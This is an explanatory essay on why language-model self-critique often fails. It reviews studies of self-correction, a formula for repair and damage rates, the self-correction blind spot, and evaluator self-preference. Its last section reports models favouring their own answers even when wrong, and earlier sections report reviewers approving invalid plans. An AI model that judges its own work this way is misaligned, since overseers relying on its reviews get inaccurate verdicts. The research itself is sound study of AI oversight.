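# Why AI self-critique fails, and what research on independent inspection says about AI oversight

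## What does it mean for a model to check its own work?

Self-critique means having a language model review its own output. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a prompt, so a developer can send an answer back to the model and ask it to find mistakes. The revised answer is sometimes better, sometimes no different, and sometimes wrong when the original was right.

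Since the 1970s, software engineers have asked similar questions about human work: who should check it, what the checker should know about it, and how much a second reader adds. One of their answers was inspection, a formal review in which trained people with assigned roles look for defects and leave the author to fix them.

Most schemes for checking AI output follow the same basic steps. An author produces a draft, and a reviewer either accepts it unchanged or rejects it, usually with a critique. After a rejection, the author revises, and the new draft may go through another review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls these stages initial response, feedback and refinement. It notes that some systems skip the feedback stage and give the model its old answer with an instruction to improve it, without identifying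 what was wrong.

A revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one (a repair), a right answer into a wrong one (damage), or a wrong answer into a different wrong answer (a miscorrection). The answer may also stay the same, since authors do not act on every critique. Uptake is the share of critiques after which the author changes its work.

### Who the reviewer can be

In the simplest arrangement, the model reviews its draft in the same conversation where it wrote it. The request for a critique follows the draft, so the model processes all its earlier reasoning along with the answer it is judging.

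A developer can instead open a new session and give the same model only the task and the draft. This reviewer has context independence because it does not see the conversation or reasoning that produced the draft. It still has the same trained weights, and so quite possibly the same gaps. Using a different model gives model independence, but two models trained on similar text can still have correlated errors, meaning that both miss the same mistakes more often than you would expect from their separate miss rates.

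A tool such as a compiler, test suite or proof checker is a different kind of reviewer. It provides an external signal, meaning evidence about the work that the work's author did not generate. A person can also provide one by looking something up or trying the product, but a person who only reads the draft may add just a second opinion.

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model reviewing and revising its own output without new information from any tool, person or other model. Even within this definition, "self" can mean quite different things, as the early systems show.

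### Where the practice came from

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic made early large-scale use of self-critique in *Constitutional AI*, which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful text. They gave a model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply, then asked it in the same conversation to critique that reply and rewrite it. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt, each time using one of 16 written principles, and trained another model on the rewrites. The process had no option to keep a reply unchanged, which made sense because the first replies were typically harmful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful anyway. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite made no noticeable difference.

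*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) moved the loop from training to everyday use. One model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds and with no extra training. The feedback prompt contained the task and the current draft, while the rewriting prompt also contained every earlier draft and comment. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average over single-pass output. The largest gains came on tasks judged by human or GPT-4 preference, such as dialogue replies. In mathematics the gain was 0.2 points at most. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's failure to tell whether there was any error, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good.

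*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, divided the work into roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model turns a failing score into written advice for the actor's next try. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method solved 91% of the problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. But the evaluator often had help from outside the model. In a simulation of household chores, one version used a hand-written rule that called for reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. For programs, the evaluator ran tests that the model had written. On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it compared each answer with the reference answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

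### Why checking looked easier than producing

Much of this work rested on the belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) raised the objection that a model that understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it, and replied that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They compared this with NP problems in computer science, whose solutions a computer can verify quickly even when nobody knows a quick way to find them. Sudoku is a familiar example.

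Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, extended the argument beyond mathematics in a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He noted that spectators who could never play a professional match can tell who is winning it. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. (This is only modestly better than chance. If committees accept about a quarter of papers, they would agree on about 62% by chance alone.) Leike also listed exceptions: it is easier to write your signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. He left open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer is not allowed to run it.

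Checking an answer can take less computation than producing one. In an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o did as well on 181 maths problems by checking a much smaller model's drafts as by solving the problems itself. It used 193 tokens (word fragments) per prompt when checking and 483 when solving.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, objected that the comparison with NP has little to do with language models. They tied this objection to a view of models as engines of approximate retrieval, but it does not depend on that view. Complexity theory describes how the computation required by the best algorithm grows with the size of the problem. A short program can check a graph colouring by looping over the edges and comparing colours. A language model may not carry out that loop, and so may get the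 verdict wrong even when the loop is short. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes the idea that checking is easier than generating as an implicit assumption of self-correction research, and cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them.

Even where checking work is easier than producing it, a reviewer can still pass bad work or reject good work. How much harm each mistake does depends on the author.

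### What a review does to accuracy

Take a batch of answers, of which a share *a* is right before the review. Four more numbers describe what follows:

- *r*, the recall: the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects.
- *g*, the repair probability: the chance that a revision after a justified rejection gives a right answer.
- *f*, the false rejection rate: the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects.
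- *d*, the damage probability: the chance that a revision after a false rejection gives a wrong answer.

If accepted answers go out unchanged, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* × *g* − *a* × *f* × *d*

The first term is the share of answers that are repaired. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the batch, the reviewer catches a share *r* of them, and the author fixes a share *g* of those. The second term measures damage in the same way. Miscorrections appear in neither term because the answer is wrong before and after.

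Now suppose, as an invented example, that *r* = 0.6, *g* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5. This looks like a decent reviewer. It catches most errors and wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. Here is what it does to two authors who each submit 1,000 answers:

| Starting accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Repaired | Right answers rejected | Damaged | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
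| 60% | 240 of 400 | 96 | 60 of 600 | 30 | 66.6% |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 12 | 95 of 950 | 47.5 | 91.45% |

The same reviewer, behaving the same way, raises the weaker author's accuracy by 6.6 points and lowers the stronger author's by about 3.6. This is because a strong author leaves few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. If the reviewer fixes and spoils answers at these rates, the gains and losses cancel at a starting accuracy of about 83%.

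Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, makes the same calculation with two rates, a correction rate (*r* × *g* here) and a corruption rate (*f* × *d*). To break even, the correction rate must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the corruption rate, which is 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. With the invented reviewer, the loop corrupts 5% of right answers, so at 95% accuracy it would have to correct 95% of wrong answers to break even, but it corrects only 24%.

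Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, also derives the identity, calls it a base-rate effect, and supplies counts from real models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, initially got 230 of the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test right. A second pass corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. Those 44 were 19% of its initial right answers, but losing them had little effect on the overall score because so few answers were right to begin with. A model that started at 95% accuracy, with the same rates of correction and damage, would lose about 16 points.

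The rates would not stay the same. Reitich stresses that they apply to one operation on one set of tasks with one kind of input, and are not fixed properties of a model. A stronger model may well be a better reviewer, with a higher *r* and a lower *f*, but its remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and hypothesizes that strong models make "deeper" errors. If so, *g* falls as *a* rises, which makes the calculation less favorable for a strong author. The paper's results also show why detection and repair need separate rates. One of the weaker models, GPT-3.5, detected 82% of its errors and the other, a Claude model, only 10%, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors than the stronger model did, so asking for a better answer can apparently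 repair an error that the model never identified.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. It finds a trade-off between the two when the prompt changes, so a developer can't simply raise one rate without affecting the other.

Repeating the review does not make up for a bad reviewer. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy gradually settles at the break-even point, 83% in the example, whether it starts above or below. Accuracy can keep rising towards 100% only if revision never turns a right answer wrong. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula for this case, in which the share of wrong answers shrinks by the same factor each round. With the example's correction rate of 24% and no damage to right answers, an author that starts at 60% accuracy would reach about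 82% after three rounds and 90% after five. The experiment behind the formula prevented damage by using an oracle, a checker that has the true answers and stops revision once an answer is right.

### Finding errors and carrying a signal

Researchers often summarise a reviewer's performance using recall, precision and F1. Recall is *r* in the formula, and precision is the share of rejections that are justified. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The invented reviewer has a recall of 60% with either author. Its precision is 80% with the weaker author (240 of 300 rejections) and 24% with the stronger one (30 of 125), so its F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The reviewer is the same in both cases, so low precision may only mean that the author made few errors.

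Recall alone misleads in the other direction. A reviewer that flips a coin over each of the weaker author's 1,000 answers rejects, on average, 200 of the 400 wrong ones and 300 of the 600 right ones. Its owner can truthfully report finding 200 errors, but the rejected and accepted piles are each 40% wrong, the same as the whole batch, so the verdicts give no reason to trust one answer more than another. This is true whenever *r* equals *f*, whatever their shared value. With the repair and damage probabilities used above, the coin-flipper lowers the author's accuracy by 7 points. A reviewer that rejects everything finds all 400 errors and lowers accuracy by 14 points.

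Such a loop can still raise accuracy if rewriting helps more than it hurts, as it did with the mostly harmful first replies in *Constitutional AI*. The improvement then comes from the rewriting, so rewriting every answer would work better and make the review unnecessary.

F1 can also give a high score to a reviewer that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer that rejects everything has a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.82. The invented reviewer, which does tell right from wrong, scores 0.73. Their false rejection rates, 100% and 10% respectively, distinguish them. Some papers report the complement of this rate, specificity, which is the share of right answers the reviewer accepts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports it alongside recall. Without a count of right answers rejected,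 a count of errors found cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one that rejects answers at random.

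## When does self-critique make answers worse?

The formula shows how a review can lower accuracy, but it takes experiments to show when that happens. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known one, reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer and report any problems, and then asked the question again with the review included. They repeated this for up to two rounds and gave the model no outside information. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The other models answered a random sample of 200 questions from each. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

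| Model | GSM8K, first answer | One round | Two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

All four models finished with lower scores than they started with on both tests. Some losses were small, such as GPT-4-Turbo's 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is three questions out of 200. But GPT-4 lost 13 questions on the same test, and one round of self-critique halved GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA.

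On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than it fixed a wrong one. Huang and colleagues think self-critique did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. They concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models leave errors in their own output that they would catch in someone else's.

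### Why earlier studies found gains

Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. They used an oracle to stop revision once an answer was correct, so revision could not make a correct answer wrong. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

Critique may explain very little of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so a wrong answer leaves four, and two random guesses among those four find the right one half the time. That alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Stechly and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that never repeats an answer can solve any question with *n* options after *n* − 1 accurate rejections.

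A weak first prompt can also make self-correction look good. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all the words, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. In a rerun by Huang and colleagues, self-correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to require all the words, the model used 81.8% of them, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

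One round of self-correction takes three model calls. A developer could instead use those calls to get three separate answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. It doesn't require judging any answer, and it works when right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. One round of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 points, while taking the most common of three answers raised a slightly older release's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

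Huang and colleagues ran their full compute-matched comparison between majority voting and debate, in which copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting reached 88.2%. They argue that debate is best seen as an indirect form of voting, in which the copies converge on an answer instead of having their answers counted.

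Kamoi and colleagues turned these complaints into criteria for a fair test. The model's first answer should be the best it can give with the information the reviewer will have. Self-correction should not use anything a real user would lack, such as an answer key. Anyone who claims that self-correction beats other methods should compare it with strong ones, including voting. They applied these criteria to literature up to May 2024 and found no study showing that self-correction works reliably on general tasks when the feedback comes from a prompted model. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as questions whose answer is a list of items the model can check one at a time.

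### Puzzles that a program can check

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 100 problems from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand must move blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. Software can verify every answer. GPT-4 wrote a plan, judged it in response to a separate prompt, and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. A single attempt solved 40% of the problems, and the self-critique loop solved 55%. The loop solved 88% when a conventional plan checker replaced GPT-4 as the reviewer.

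So self-critique helped here. Valmeekam and colleagues write in their abstract that it appears to diminish performance, but that is true only in comparison with the plan checker. They acknowledge that the extra attempts may explain some of the gain.

They also report that GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the loop ended with. This 84% overstates how often GPT-4 approves a bad plan, because the loop stops at the first approval, so nearly all final plans are approved ones. When Stechly and colleagues later tested GPT-4's verdicts on 500 plans, it approved 19% of the invalid ones. Still, 38 of the 92 approved plans that the loop gave the user did not work.

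Stechly and colleagues extended the experiment to three more puzzles, again with 100 problems each. In Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the task is to colour points so that no two connected points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with obscure names for the actions and objects.

| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved by a 15-answer vote | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
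|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 21% | 90% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 96% | 93% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 15% | 81% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 97% | 99% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong, so the loop discarded correct answers and usually continued until it ran out of rounds. In Blocksworld, the verdicts did separate good plans from bad, and accuracy rose. Two of the three declines in accuracy were only two and four problems, so most of the evidence for harm comes from graph colouring.

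Huang and colleagues' result on voting also doesn't extend to the puzzles in the table. A vote over 15 answers barely changed the score on any of them, and on Blocksworld it did worse than self-critique. This is probably because voting suits questions with one short answer, while each of these puzzles has many valid solutions, so two right answers seldom match.

Two years after the planning studies, a Google DeepMind group replied with *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). They raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5% using only the model's own critique. Their prompt told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check that they held, and write out the resulting state. On a somewhat harder set, this prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. A general request to verify the plan took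 accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%, which is within the margin of error, so the vague request made the reviewer useless in this case but not harmful. The number of model calls also fell by almost half with the general request, evidently because the reviewer approved plans sooner.

### Do most revisions end wrong?

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, propose a common mechanism behind such failures. They treat any change of answer as a sign that the model has detected an error, and count how often the new answer is wrong. The models either reviewed their own answers once or debated in groups of three over five rounds. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of revisions ended in a wrong answer. For the six combinations that used self-correction, the range was 65% to 89%. Nilayam and colleagues infer that more rounds or more agents cannot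 raise expected accuracy unless the share of revisions that end in a wrong answer changes.

That does not follow. Miscorrections don't lower accuracy, and the questions a model first gets wrong are mostly hard ones, so a second try will often fail too. If a model revises 100 wrong answers and gets 16 right, 84% of its revisions end wrong, but it has gained 16 correct answers. In Nilayam and colleagues' own data, when copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of revisions ended wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They attribute most of that gain to an effect like majority voting in the first exchange, but the result still shows that accuracy can improve even when most revisions end wrong.

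The key figure is how many right answers the revisions made wrong. Nilayam and colleagues state that less than 2% of revisions changed a right answer, which would make the damage negligible, but their accuracy figures contradict this.

Self-correction lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over three runs, the model changed 126 of about 580 answers, and 43 of the new answers were right. Each question has only one right option, so all 43 replaced wrong answers. Those repairs alone would have raised accuracy by about 7 points. Because the number of right answers instead fell by about 12, roughly 55 of the revisions (44%) must have turned right answers wrong, though a few of these may be answers that the scoring script could not read. In terms of the earlier formula, self-correction repaired 22% of wrong answers and damaged 14% of right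 ones. At that damage rate and a starting accuracy of 66.5%, it would have had to repair about 28% of wrong answers to break even.

The result is the same for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose accuracy fell from 42% to 33% when three copies of it debated GSM8K problems. The copies made 426 revisions, and 2% of that is about eight. But the published rates imply about 900 individual answers per round, so a nine-point fall is a net loss of about 80 correct answers. Even if the score counts only each group's majority answer, the net loss is 27 correct answers, more than eight revisions could produce.

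The corrected data agree fairly well with the findings of Huang and colleagues. These models fixed many wrong answers and spoiled many right ones, and the gains and losses often nearly cancelled out. Five of the eight debates ended within two points of where they began.

### Do newer models still harm their answers?

Most of those runs used models without extended reasoning, the long working-out that newer models do before they answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of model in a benchmark called CorrectBench, which applies a range of correction methods to seven tests of about 100 questions each and averages the results over several models.

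The outcome depended heavily on the method. Self-Refine raised accuracy on all six tests where it was tried, including by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on GPQA. Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on CommonSenseQA. RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues had reused for those two tests, raised accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 3.7 on CommonSenseQA.

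The gains should be discounted somewhat because the first answers came from a plain prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no review, raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine did. On GPQA, the plain prompt scored 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions, so some of the 22-point gain there probably comes from a poor starting point. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tests, with slight gains on some and slight losses on others.

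In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked more recent models, in neutral wording, to critique their answers, and accuracy mostly rose. They also published how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table shows some of their results on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

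| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open-ended | 80.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

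Self-critique still turns some right answers wrong, but in most of these runs it corrects more answers than it spoils. Some of the small net changes come from many answers changing in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers on HLE but still improved slightly, because it corrected slightly more wrong ones. Its accuracy was 11% on multiple-choice questions, so this looks like one set of guesses replacing another. Stav and colleagues did not compare any of these gains with voting, so their results don't show whether self-critique was a good use of the extra calls.

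*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* bases its "accuracy-correction paradox", the finding that weaker models fix a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, on very few errors from the strong model. That model, DeepSeek, made 30 errors in 500 problems and fixed 5 of them, while GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The "deeper errors" explanation relies on error types that the models themselves assigned. Because the experiment reviewed only wrong answers, it could not measure how often self-critique turns correct answers into wrong ones.

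Strong models may well leave harder errors behind on some kinds of task, but this does not look like a general rule. In Stav and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired about 9% of its errors on the open-ended BBEH tasks, the lowest rate of the five models. On SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it repaired all of its errors, the highest rate.

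Recent models' answers can still get much worse under a different prompt. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested models on 200 questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 right answers to 132, correcting ten wrong answers and changing nine right ones to wrong. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67 because it tended to treat the question as a sign that its answer was wrong. "Are you sure?" challenges an answer rather than requesting a critique, so this drop is probably larger than most review prompts would cause.

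### Where harm is likely

High starting accuracy is the first warning sign because, as already explained, it leaves more right answers to damage. Zhang considers this effect especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. But self-critique can still help a model that starts with a high score. On open-ended BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 81% and damaged only 0.5% of its right answers. Its repair rate had to be about 4 times its damage rate to break even, and it was 19 times. A model with a low starting score can also get worse if its reviewer rejects everything, as GPT-4 did in graph colouring when it fell from 16% to 2%.

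Self-critique is also more likely to make answers worse when the prompt presumes an error. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares follow-up prompts over six turns. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 9 to 10 points on a maths test under two mild prompts and 30 points under an adversarial one. More rounds do not reliably undo the damage. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model may fix a mistake in one round and make a new one two rounds later.

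Neutral wording does not always help. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K score fell by only half a point. With the same prompt, Llama-2's CommonSenseQA score fell from 64% to 24% in one round, a worse result than with either of the other wordings they tried. How often the model changes its answer may be a better guide than the prompt's wording. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or the task set-up needs changing.

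The remaining condition is that the review adds no new information. Huang and colleagues argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt has already given its best answer to that prompt, so a second prompt without new facts mostly adds a bias. This doesn't always hold, because a second pass also gives the model more room to work, and all five models that Stav and colleagues tested on SAT problems benefited from it. But in the graph-colouring experiment, a little information made a large difference. With its own critiques, GPT-4 solved 2% of the problems. When Stechly and colleagues replaced those critiques with a program that only marked each answer right or wrong, it solved 38%. It solved 40% when they gave it no feedback and repeated the same question up to 15 times, stopping once the program accepted an answer.

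## Why do models miss their own mistakes?

In the graph-colouring experiment, the weak point was GPT-4's verdict on its own work. Such poor verdicts have three main explanations, each with a different prediction. If the model lacks the knowledge to recognise an error, it should miss the same error in anyone's work. If it has the knowledge but does not apply it to text it has already written, it should correct the error when someone else makes it. If it favours its own work, it should rate its own answer above another model's answer of equal quality.

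### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish between the first two explanations. Each item pairs a question with a wrong answer. In one version, Tsui put the wrong answer in the model's own turn of the conversation and let the model continue writing. In the other, Tsui put the same words in the user's turn and had the model reply. A model that corrects the error in the user's turn but not in its own must know enough to correct it.

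Accuracy here means the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer. The blind spot compares the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

The blind spot is 0% if the model does equally well whether the error is in the user's turn or its own, and 100% if it never recovers from an error in its own turn. For example, on GSM8K solutions with a planted mistake, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 1.9% when it was in its own, which gives a blind spot of 97%.

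The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two of the few closed models that let an outsider write the start of their reply. The test included 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of these errors when they appeared in the user's turn, but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own.

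The two versions differ in more than who seems to have written the error, though. The model has to reply to an error in the user's turn, but after an error in its own turn it can simply stop, since the answer may already look complete and nobody has asked it to check. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely models correct themselves unprompted, and asking for a review might change the result. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation.

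### What sets off a correction

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models, in per cent. The third set contains maths solutions with mistakes that language models actually made.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Genuine model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
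| Model's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The word "Wait" gives no hint of where the error is or what the right answer would be, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five collections of examples used to train chat models, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning traces, it contained 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 traces that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the GSM8K items, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn. That fall also shrinks the blind spot, so the percentage somewhat overstates the gain on that set. More than 98% of the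 traces were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The 64.5% average therefore doesn't describe them, or the many recent models that work this way.

In the last experiment, Tsui studied the activations of two small models, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as a model reads text. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of the error in both versions of each item and took the average difference. This difference, which Tsui calls the conversational-role direction, marks whether the text is in the model's turn or the user's. Tsui then left the error in the model's turn but shifted the activations towards the user's-turn state. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K items rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Random shifts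 of the same size had almost no effect. A direction calculated from the GSM8K items also raised accuracy on the other two sets, though not clearly for Qwen on the trivial questions. This is good evidence that an error's place in the conversation can prevent a model from making a correction it is able to make. "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

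### Errors that models make themselves

Most of these errors were not the tested model's own. Tsui also showed three small models their own mistakes, placed in the user's turn, and they reached the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which had fixed 65.2% of the planted GSM8K errors, fixed 9.9% of its own errors on a separate collection of maths problems. Part of the gap arises because the problems in that collection were harder, but leaving out its two hardest sources raised the figure only to 12.4%.

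This result matters more for self-critique than the 64.5% does, because a planted error can be one the model would never have made. A model's own mistakes are mostly on problems it finds hard, and moving its answer to the user's turn doesn't make those problems easier. For these models, relabelling their work as someone else's would correct few of their own mistakes.

Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to fix. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the remaining errors, or their own faulty reasoning may have misled them just as much when it appeared in the user's turn. They also got no credit for noticing an error that they could not fix, so they may have detected a larger share of the errors than their accuracy suggests. The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might correct more errors.

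### A proposed mathematical explanation

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a formal theory of the blind spot. It treats an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state, which each step of writing multiplies by a matrix. The product of these matrices represents the whole text. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and determines whether the disturbance grows or dies away when the product is applied repeatedly.

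They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then grows until the model's later predictions agree with it. A correction word works if the relative size of its disturbance exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They report ρ above 1.2 for two conventional models with blind spots above 60%, and below 0.85 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

The argument has serious faults:

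- The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state and the user's error as ordinary text. In Tsui's experiment, both errors were ordinary text that the experimenter had inserted.
- When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold for a correction word is zero or negative, so any word at all should work. These are the only models that are supposed to have a blind spot. To explain "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu assume that ρ is 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot to remove.
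- The proof derives that the word's disturbance must be below the threshold, but the theorem requires it to be above.
- They report a blind spot of 64.5% across their four models before any correction. This is the same as Tsui's average for 14 models, but their own figures for the four average 36%.

Even if the measurements of ρ are sound, the models with low values are the ones trained for reasoning, and that training could explain their smaller blind spots without the theory.

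### Do models favour their own work?

The third explanation became prominent in 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models tended to prefer their own news summaries, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. However, a strong model may prefer its own work because that work is better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The objection was largely right. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

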